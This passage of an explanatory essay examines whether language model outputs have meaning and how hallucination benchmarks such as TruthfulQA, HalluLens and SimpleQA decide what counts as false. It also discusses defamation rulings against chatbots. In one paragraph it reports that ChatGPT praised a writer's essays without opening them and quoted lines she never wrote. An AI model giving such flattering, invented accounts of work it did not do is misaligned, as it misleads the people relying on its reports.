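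Their rough test for this kind of inheritance is whether the output would reliably have a property if the training text had it, and lack the property if the training text lacked it. They propose intelligibility as the property. A string of words is intelligible if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Being grammatical isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Modern models produce intelligible text almost all the time, and a model that learned from gibberish would produce gibberish. So the models' sentences can mean something, even when they are false, as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is.

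This test gives a clearer reason to treat modern models differently from bigrams than the depth of their analysis does. A modern model computes the next token from all the text before it, so "Peano" affects whether "Turin" or "Bologna" follows. The test is rough, as Lederman and Mahowald admit, and it doesn't specify how reliable a model must be before its sentences mean something.

### New names for new things

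The account has difficulty explaining names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person and give only true facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, took part in the work of the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the name is new, as the task required, no training text uses it for him, so the model had no earlier reference to pass on. In their second example, the model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they did not exist.

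Human intentions might matter in other ways. People rate a model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this stage could do the task nearly as well. Wheeler relies on the developers' intentions. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot could name the parts of a picture. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, since a random process could have produced the same prompt.

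The puzzle disappears if models have beliefs and intentions of their own, because a model could then introduce a name intending it to stand for something, as a person does. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well, by making accurate predictions across many situations without much effort. Knowing that a person wants coffee helps to predict what they will buy, but an apple's "desire" to fall gives no independent way to predict when it will fall. Likewise, if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may write that Lu teaches students and reads French. This is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu than by calculating with its weights.

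A model can hallucinate and still have beliefs in this sense, which do not require consciousness. For example, a model that states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard may later say that Lu's office is in Cambridge, as we would expect if it believed the first claim. If the model contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would stop attributing beliefs to it.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names provide some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, though they have some sympathy for the simpler reply that such names don't refer to anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, object that intentions don't determine what a text is about, even when a person writes it. Suppose a friend plays the Marion Starlight game thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, but muddles the history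 and describes Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić hold that the text is still about Robespierre. This is less clear than they suggest, because one could also say that the friend made several false statements about Barras. The problem doesn't arise for most questions in hallucination tests, which are about people and things that already have names.

### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's text has even derivative meaning. They argue as follows:

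1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions to communicate and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

If they are right, "Peano taught in Bologna" is not false when a model writes it, and "Peano taught in Turin" is not true.

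Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her word meant the animal, even though her listeners had every reason to think she meant the sports equipment. "Tall" works similarly. A five-year-old who measures 130 cm is tall for his age but short for a human being, and the speaker's intention determines which comparison counts.

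Some words may be neither ambiguous nor dependent on context, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. Marks and sounds have meaning only by convention, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks and sounds, so something has to determine whose conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. They think the speaker's intention determines this, within the limits of what an audience could recognise. The intention can be implicit, and it is enough that Sita says "bat" because she is thinking of the animal.

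For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how models process text. Tokens often don't match units of meaning. The tokeniser gives "bat" the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket, so the model gives it the same vector (a list of numbers). Similar programs learn from protein data or brain scans, and nothing in the calculation indicates that the numbers stand for words. Training only rewards predicting tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and wants to answer the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find nothing like this in a model, which has stored only correlations between tokens.

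Their point about "bat" holds only for the first step, however. Stone and Stojnić explain that a transformer, the usual design for current models, then recomputes each word's vector using the words around it. Training pushes the vector for "racket" in one direction when the word appears near "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it appears near "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite studies that found such distinctions between word senses inside trained models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a vector which separates two senses is still not an intention to use one of them. But their second premise would then rest on a view of intentions that an interpretationist would not accept.

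Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the idea that a word such as "and" gets its meaning from the way people reason with it. For example, people can infer A from "A and B". A model can follow that pattern, but so can an AND-gate, an electrical component whose output is on only when both inputs are on. They conclude that the pattern gives "and" its ordinary meaning only if the things it joins are already claims.

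If a language model's outputs have no meaning, we need another explanation for why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. For example, a model asked whether any mammals can fly may reply that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and so comes to believe something true. On their view, the model meant nothing, and the reader picked the interpretation most likely to be informative.

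Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, because a copier preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that models do anything comparable. A model trained on texts from an imaginary community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, would presumably end up with the same weights and write the same sentences as a model trained on English. They conclude that a model is not sensitive to intelligibility. This argument seems to count equally against photocopies, since a photocopier would also produce identical pages in both communities, yet each page would still mean what its original meant. Their stronger objection is that a model changes its sources, and an inaccurate enough copy loses the meaning of the original.

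### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić start from three views that can't all be right. People treat chatbots' text as meaningful, many philosophers think meaningful text requires an intention to communicate, and there are good reasons to think chatbots have no such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in recent work, treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with intentions of its own. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires an intention to communicate, whether the text comes from a chatbot or a person.

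Slips of the tongue are their best evidence. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say that rats do. The statement is false and would lose a point in a trivia contest, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". Similarly, a doctor might mean to remind a child of a test at 4 pm but send the message to a nurse instead. If the nurse then tests a patient at 4 pm, it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to mean something.

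Stone and Stojnić draw on psychological models of speech in which a thought activates several related words in a speaker's mental vocabulary, and the most active one usually comes out. Which word the speaker has used depends on which entry was selected and on that entry's history, regardless of which word the speaker wanted. They argue that a language model also selects from items it acquired from human use. Its words are therefore English words, and the conventions of English give them their ordinary meanings. Similarly, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

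Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a person who says "rats" instead of "cats" by mistake is still trying to speak English. Slips show that a word can have a meaning its speaker did not intend, but they don't show that words can have meaning without any intentions behind them. The chess program is a better example for that stronger claim, though what makes something a chess move may be simpler than what makes something a statement.

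Context is harder to explain on Stone and Stojnić's account. They argue that rules of discourse, not intentions, settle what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to him. The sentence's structure fixes the pronoun, but something must still determine which structure it has on a given occasion, and it is unclear what does so when a model writes it.

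They also point to the way people criticise chatbots. In 2025 Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised work it had not opened and quoted lines she had never written. A critic who calls those quotations hallucinations has to take the text as a claim about what her essays contain. This does not show which of the two papers is right, because a reader who only pretends that a competent speaker wrote the text can make the same criticism.

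### Readers who supply the truth condition

Anyone who doubts that a model's text has a meaning of its own can fall back on this pretence, which still gives the text a truth condition.

Some philosophers go further and hold that the reader's interpretation gives the text a real meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising way for a bibliotechnist to explain invented names, but it counts too many things as meaningful. If the wind shaped sand into "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the pattern would mean as much as the same words written by a person. Cappelen and Dever's earlier book seems to avoid this by favouring interpretations that give the reader knowledge. But a frog that croaked only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounded like "rain", would then be using an English word. These examples don't count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who claim only that readers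 pretend the text has meaning.

Baggio and Murphy's worry that the burden of truth would fall on readers, in "an arena of competing interpreters and interpretations", applies to hallucination tests too. Suppose a model's report contains two sentences that Hattiangadi and Schoubye use as an example: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." One grader thinks Maya wore the glasses, learns that she did not, and marks the claim false. Another thinks Sita wore them and marks it true. The graders could ask a human author who was meant. They could also ask a model, but if its words have no meaning of their own, its answer is only more text to interpret.

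The worry is slight for "Peano taught in Bologna", since an English reader would struggle to find a second interpretation. It becomes serious when a sentence is ambiguous and someone has a stake in the outcome, such as a developer with a poor score, who has a motive to look for more favorable interpretations.

### A court's reasonable reader

When readers could understand a statement differently, defamation law uses a reasonable reader's interpretation. *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After more requests, it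 produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl discovered the error within about an hour and a half and never published the story, but Walters sued OpenAI.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. Georgia law required Walters to show that the output could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have understood it that way. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she relied on the disclaimers Riehl had seen, his past experience of made-up answers and the suit's date, which was too recent for ChatGPT's training data. She also found no negligence, no "actual malice" and no recoverable damages. Walters had argued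 in a brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …".

The disclaimers affected what Riehl could reasonably believe, but the summary was still false and still about Walters, and a hallucination test would rightly count it as an error. If a disclaimer could change that, a developer could reduce its hallucination rate to zero by printing a warning under every answer.

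In June 2026 a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own statements. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams. Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026) reports Google's defence that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this defence, and Google has challenged the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false accusations by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, proceed. She applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

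### True, asserted, believed and meant

A sentence can be false regardless of what its producer asserts, believes or means. To assert something is to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. To believe it is to take it to be true, and to mean it is to intend to convey it. A historian who misremembers Peano's career and describes it wrongly asserts, believes and means something false. A liar asserts and means something false without believing it. Someone who accidentally says "rats" instead of "cats" neither believes nor means the resulting sentence. If a page with a false sentence blows into a photocopier and is copied, the sentence on the copy is also false, although the machine doesn't believe or assert anything.

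Stone and Stojnić ask whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true in Claude's output and leave aside whether Claude means it. Evidence about a model's beliefs could help show whether it was lying, or whether it would repeat a mistake in other words, but would not change whether the sentence is true. Responsibility is also a separate question, since a court can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says without deciding whether the chatbot asserted it.

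A hallucination test therefore needs only a rule for reading the output and a sentence that, read by that rule, has a truth condition the grader can check against the test's standard. The rule might be, for example, to take a sentence as a competent speaker would have meant it in reply to the same prompt. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave room for such a test, because they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". They would object to saying that the model said something false, but they could accept the test's count of false sentences.

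Under this rule, a grader would mark the bigram model's "Peano taught in Bologna" as false, although Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it says anything. This verdict does no harm, because a user who trusts the sentence ends up with the wrong city whether or not it says anything. The sentence about the red glasses is harder to grade. If both readings are natural and lead to different verdicts, the test makers have to specify which one counts or leave the sentence unscored.

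## Checked against the world, a source or the training data

Two graders can agree on what a sentence means but disagree on whether it is a hallucination, because they compare it with different things. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user supplies a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it is not faithful to the passage, while one who works on general questions might accept it because it is factual.

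### Contradicted by the source or missing from it

Early research on hallucination studied tasks that give the model a source text. Liu and colleagues trace the term to a 2019 paper on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called any words in a summary a hallucination if the article did not support them. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain.

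One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A program summarised it with a sentence about "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but doesn't support combining them this way, so the error is intrinsic. Another program called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, and "Nigel" is extrinsic because it appears nowhere in the article. A third program gave the year of the election as 2016, which is also extrinsic, although it is correct. The BBC journalist's summary included the same year.

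Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read summaries of 500 articles, written by four programs and by the journalists. All three marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated in 73 to 79 percent of the programs' summaries, depending on the program, and in 77 percent of the journalists'. The journalists had mostly added facts, because each of their summaries was the article's opening sentence and the rest of the article didn't always repeat its contents. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore have rated the journalists about the same as the programs of 2020. A test of truth would separate them better, since annotators who looked up the programs' extrinsic hallucinations found more than 90 percent of them wrong, whereas the researchers presumed that the journalists' facts were right. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background knowledge if the additions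 are correct and improve the summary.

Later authors kept the two words but defined them differently. In a widely cited 2023 survey, Ziwei Ji and colleagues used "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that cannot be verified from it. For example, one program had described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the program made the phrase out of material in the article, but under the 2023 definition it is extrinsic because the article neither confirms nor denies it.

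In *HALoGEN*, a benchmark with nine kinds of task, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) also count an addition to a summary as a hallucination even if it is true. They examined 100 hallucinated statements from summaries by the more capable models they tested. Of these, 83 percent misrepresented something in the document and 17 percent added an outside fact. In 2020, most hallucinations were additions. But the 2020 programs had learned from summaries by journalists who routinely added facts, so the reversal may reflect differences in the training examples more than differences in the models.

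### Departure from the training data

Most questions to a chatbot come without a document, so researchers have to decide what the answer should agree with, and many choose the world. *HAD* (2025), for example, defines factuality hallucinations as content that does not fit external reality, including claims that established knowledge refutes and invented claims that nobody can verify.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that this use of the word confuses two problems. They reserve "hallucination" for output that departs from what the model had access to, meaning its training data or the user's input. They treat factuality separately, as agreement with an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. They keep "intrinsic" for departures from the input and give "extrinsic" its third meaning in five years, departure from the training data.

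Their main reason for measuring hallucination and missing knowledge separately is that the two problems have different remedies, and a developer needs to know which remedy is working. A model that declines to answer when its training data contain nothing relevant avoids hallucinating but gains no knowledge. Giving it a search engine may supply the missing facts.

Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and users question it after the 2024 Paris Olympics. The table compares the world standard, which *HAD* and most factuality tests use, with the training-data standard that Bang and colleagues prefer.

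| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The training data support it** | "Peano taught in Turin." Not a hallucination on either standard. | "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo." A hallucination on the world standard only. |
| **The training data do not support it** | "Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature", a lucky guess, since the announcement came in October 2023. A hallucination on the training-data standard only. | "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature." A hallucination on both standards. |

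The verdict on Fosse is the least certain of the four. Bang and colleagues sometimes describe hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and sometimes as lack of support in them. A lucky guess fits only the second description, because it lacks support but doesn't contradict anything. In one test, they ask about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and treat any information the model gives about them as hallucinated, which suggests that lack of support is enough.

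A supplied document can change any of these verdicts. Bang and colleagues imagine a user who provides a text in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they were held according to that text. The answer "Paris" is then a hallucination, even though it is true and the training data may well support it.

### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of claims that are false but common in the training data, predates this debate by several years. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They wanted to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The test accepts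 only the literal truth about the real world, so a superstition counts as false however many people repeat it.

The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17 percent less truthful than another 60 times smaller. Larger models did better than smaller ones on trivia questions with the same wording but no misconception behind them, which fits the idea that they had learned popular errors more thoroughly. Lin and colleagues had tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, so the 58 percent does not estimate how often GPT-3 was right in ordinary use.

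Bang and colleagues classify this as a test of factuality. A model that repeats the mirror superstition has reproduced its training data, so by their definition it has not hallucinated. They also found faults in the stored answers. One was that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which stopped being correct when Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time. Their classification helps a developer trace the error to the training data, but a user who believes the superstition is misled whether or not the error counts as a hallucination.

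### What the training data support

Agreement with the training data isn't necessarily easier to check than agreement with the world. The data are a fixed collection of text, but they include fiction. When GPT-3 was asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it produced the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Bang and colleagues count a statement as supported if any part of the training data supports it, but it isn't clear that a story about robots supports a claim about real machines.

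Incorrect and outdated pages cause a similar problem and can outnumber the correct ones. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical article on why models hallucinate, cites a study which found that large text collections from before 2020 contained far more statements that Pluto is the ninth planet than that it is a dwarf planet. Another study found that the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains appeared more often than its correction.

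Training data can also be contradictory. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a training set may contain both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. If support from any part of the data is enough, a model that writes "Kenya" has not hallucinated. Few people would want to use the word that way, but a stricter rule would have to specify which pages count, and the standard would then be those pages rather than the training data as a whole.

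Restricting the standard to good sources helps less than one might expect, because even a good source can contradict itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 single facts from English Wikipedia and used a program to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicts. The program flagged 44 of the facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere (99 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0 percent). The true rate is probably higher, because the program may have missed some. In a separate collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half were about numbers, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. Other gaps are larger. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table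 in another Wikipedia article dated the title 23 years earlier, to the year of his birth.

Such conflicts carry over into tests built on Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the claims that one fact-checking dataset labels as supported also conflict with some other passage. The makers could have labelled those claims as refuted if they had happened to pick a different article. (Makers of short-question benchmarks can remove such questions, at the cost of testing only what sources agree on.)

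Even a word-for-word match in a text may not support a model's statement. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to write Python programs, collected the software packages that the models invented, and searched for the names in large text collections. Depending on the model, they found between 38 and 72 percent of the names. In samples of the matching pages, some of the names belonged to a file in someone's project, a function within a different package or a program in another language, so those matches did not show that the package existed.

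When models gave US senators the wrong college, by contrast, the correct one was often in the training data. When they described meetings between people who could never have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. *Language Without Propositions* holds that a typical hallucination is a claim the training data do not contain, but grants that this is hard to support empirically. On this evidence, that description fits the impossible meetings but is doubtful for the packages.

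All these searches needed data that researchers could open. Only one of the eight models in the package study, an earlier OLMo, came with its training data. For the Llama and GPT models, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that may resemble what Meta and OpenAI used. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that nearly all advanced models trained on it. They have a program write 5,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and they count a reply as a hallucination if it doesn't match the program's answer. By this measure, GPT-4o hallucinated in 45 percent of the replies in which it attempted an answer. But Wikipedia is a tiny part of what a model learns from. A model that repeats a mistake from another website fails this test, although by Bang and colleagues' own definition it has not hallucinated.

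### A reference world, a view and a conflict policy

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues ask test makers to state the reference world and the conflict policy behind each test, along with what the model can see:

- The *reference world model*, *W*, is what the test treats as true. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the exchange (the question, the instructions and so on) and rules about which combinations are admissible.
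- The *view function*, *V*, selects the part of that world that the model can see when it answers, such as a retrieved page.
- The *conflict policy*, *P*, determines which source prevails when two disagree.

Given these, each claim *c* in a reply to an input *x* receives a verdict,

*T*(*x*, *c*) = true, false or unknown.

A reply hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false.

Take the question of when Louis Armstrong was born. The jazz trumpeter gave his birthday as 4 July 1900, but a baptismal record from New Orleans gives 4 August 1901. Let the reference world contain both sources, along with a rule that a person has exactly one date of birth. The verdict on an answer then depends on the policy:

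| Conflict policy | "4 July 1900" | "4 August 1901" | "4 July 1899" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record made near the time prevails | false | true | false |
| The person's own account prevails | true | false | false |
| Neither source prevails | unknown | unknown | false |

The answer "4 July 1900" counts as a hallucination if the test relies on the baptismal record, as correct if it relies on Armstrong's own statement, and as neither if it leaves the conflict unresolved. The date in 1899 fails whichever policy the test uses, because it contradicts both sources.

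A model that could see only an old encyclopedia entry with Armstrong's own date, and repeated that date, would still be hallucinating if the baptismal record takes precedence. Liu and colleagues also count the claim that Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize as a hallucination. The model in that example has no documents in view, and the claim is false because the official records name Fosse. So a model's view can explain an error, but the error still counts as a hallucination.

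Bang and colleagues' standard is awkward to state in this scheme. The reference world would be the training data, and the policy would be that support from any one page is enough. Both birthdays given for Armstrong would then be true, which breaks the rule that he had only one, so a training-data standard seems to describe a collection of texts rather than a world.

Liu and colleagues say that their definition covers the earlier ones, but the verdict "unknown" complicates this claim. The article about Goldsmith does not establish whether the election was in 2016, so "2016" should be labelled unknown and not count as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues do count it as one. The scheme of Liu and colleagues can reproduce that result if it treats the source as a complete description of the events, as they do in their own example of a company's quarterly earnings. Anything the source leaves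 out then presumably did not happen, so an added fact is false. But "false" is an odd label for the correct year of an election.

The reference world is easier to state when somebody has built it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated rooms on a grid, in chess positions and on records of work at a Linux terminal. In the grid and in chess, a program computes the right answer from the state of the simulation. GPT-5.5, a leading model when the study appeared, had the lowest error rate in the grid, 5.0 percent. It was wrong on only 0.4 percent of questions about what was directly in view, but on 25.3 percent of those about cause and effect, such as what a fire or a flood would do. Some of the rooms contain notice-boards that contradict what the model has already observed. The stated policy is that the model's own observations prevail, but models tended to answer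 from the notices instead. Such a test can show whether a model follows a conflict policy, but not which policy is right for Armstrong's birthday, because no simulation holds the full state of New Orleans in 1901.

### Evidential closure

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) proposes a condition that would stop a model from going beyond its evidence. Under this condition, called evidential closure, everything a model writes must be synonymous with a claim for which it has evidence. Two sentences are synonymous in this sense if no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false.

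Write *s*(*ℓ*) for the state of the world that a sentence *ℓ* describes. Let *A* be a function that returns 1 for states that actually obtain and 0 for all others, and let *E* be the best estimate of *A* from the model's evidence. A model is

- factual if *A*(*s*(*ℓ*)) = 1 for every sentence *ℓ* that it writes, and
- faithful if *E*(*s*(*ℓ*)) = 1 for every sentence *ℓ* that it writes.

A faithful model is also factual if its evidence is correct. Ordinary training guarantees neither property, because it adjusts the model to predict text and never supplies the values of *A*. Bouyamourn proves that training only on true sentences would not guarantee them either, because a new sentence can resemble the training sentences without being synonymous with any of them. For example, the bigram model trained on one true sentence about Peano and one about Carducci produces "Peano taught in Bologna". The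 proof shows that such errors are always possible, but it doesn't show that they are frequent.

To meet the condition, Bouyamourn suggests a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune:

1. *Learn.* Choose a body of evidence, such as an online encyclopedia, and add paraphrases of its sentences.
2. *Babble.* Let the language model write a candidate answer.
3. *Prune.* Print the answer if it is in the enlarged collection. Otherwise print "I don't know."

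If the encyclopedia contains the sentence "Peano taught in Turin", the program could print "Turin is where Peano taught" and would reject "Peano taught in Bologna". It would also withhold the lucky guess about Jon Fosse, since a true sentence without evidence does not pass. "Peano taught in Italy" follows from the evidence, because Turin is in Italy, but it isn't a paraphrase, because a person can teach in Italy without teaching in Turin. Read strictly, the condition excludes it. Bouyamourn elsewhere describes a faithful model as one whose sentences the evidence entails, and that description would allow it.

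The condition is hard to meet because a model needs a body of evidence that covers whatever users ask about and a reliable way to recognise paraphrases, and it has to decline everything else. Bouyamourn expects collecting evidence to be a tighter limit than model size, and offers the procedure as a conceptual framework because generating answers only to reject them is inefficient. The proofs also assume that every sentence describes exactly one state of the world, which is not true of ambiguous sentences.

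Evidential closure does not settle conflicts between sources either. If the evidence includes both Armstrong's own account and the baptismal record, and neither is ranked above the other, the program can print either birthday. Bouyamourn acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields, and whoever sets up the procedure has to decide what counts before the model writes anything.

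## Short questions with one stored answer

A test with stored answers fixes what counts as true before any model replies. This works if each question has a single correct answer and the stored answer is that one. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a good case for checking both conditions because Wei and colleagues describe in detail how they chose the questions, and researchers at Google later searched them for faults.

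### Writing questions with one answer

Many of the rules for SimpleQA's annotators were about wording. Annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would be right, so they had to ask for a city or a company. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer had to stay the same over time. In the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, Meredith's partner may change as new seasons appear, so a question about him had to name the season. Annotators could not add "as of 2023" because Wei and colleagues thought it would make the questions contrived.

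The second annotator answered the question without seeing the writer's answer and added one to three sources to the writer's own. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Requiring two websites may protect against errors less than it seems to, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions and many other sites repeat its content.

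Questions also had to be hard. Each writer looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary questions. The rule may also have let in some questions with wrong recorded answers, because the models' correct replies would look like mistakes and the question would be kept. The second annotator would usually catch this, but not if both relied on the same mistaken page.

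Once the set was complete, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator. The grader marked 56 of this person's answers wrong. In 15 cases the grader was mistaken, in 7 the annotator had given an incomplete answer, and in 6 the answer contradicted the annotator's own source. That left 28 questions with a real fault, which gives the estimated error rate of about 3 percent. This estimate depends on the grader never having accepted a wrong answer, and it can't include errors on which all three people agreed.

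Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify by road or by air. Wikipedia and History.com disagree about the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition has two correct answers, since the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

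### How the grader compares two texts

The grader's instructions are mostly examples. In one, the stored answer is "Malia and Sasha", the names of Barack Obama's daughters. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" and "Malia" alone both count as incorrect. If the reply names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other daughter, it counts as not attempted. Spelling mistakes in a name don't matter if it is clearly the same name, and "Michelle" is enough as the name of Obama's wife.

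Numerical answers are harder to grade. The instructions require a reply to be correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer. If the stored answer is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct because both round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect. But another example in the same instructions accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. The example is meant to show that a reply may leave out the unit, but a grader that followed it would accept a number that the rounding rule excludes.

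Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the grader on only two. They don't present this as a formal study. Most replies to such short questions are easy to grade, so a random sample would contain few difficult ones.

### What Google's audit removed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Lukas Haas and four colleagues at Google reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000. The table lists each step and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions that remained. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is almost the same as its percentage of correct answers.

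| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Drop questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
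| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Rewrite numeric answers as ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of these cuts have little to do with wrong answers. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, and several about the season and episode in which something happened in *South Park*. Such repetition makes a score depend too much on whether a model has learned one narrow subject.

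Two steps tested whether each question had a single right answer. The team compared OpenAI's sources with what several models found by searching the web. When the answer was not a number, they corrected the stored answer where possible and otherwise dropped questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers. When it was a number, they dropped the question unless all the sources fell within 5 percent of the stored answer. The two steps reduced the set by 12 percent, from 1,218 questions to 1,073.

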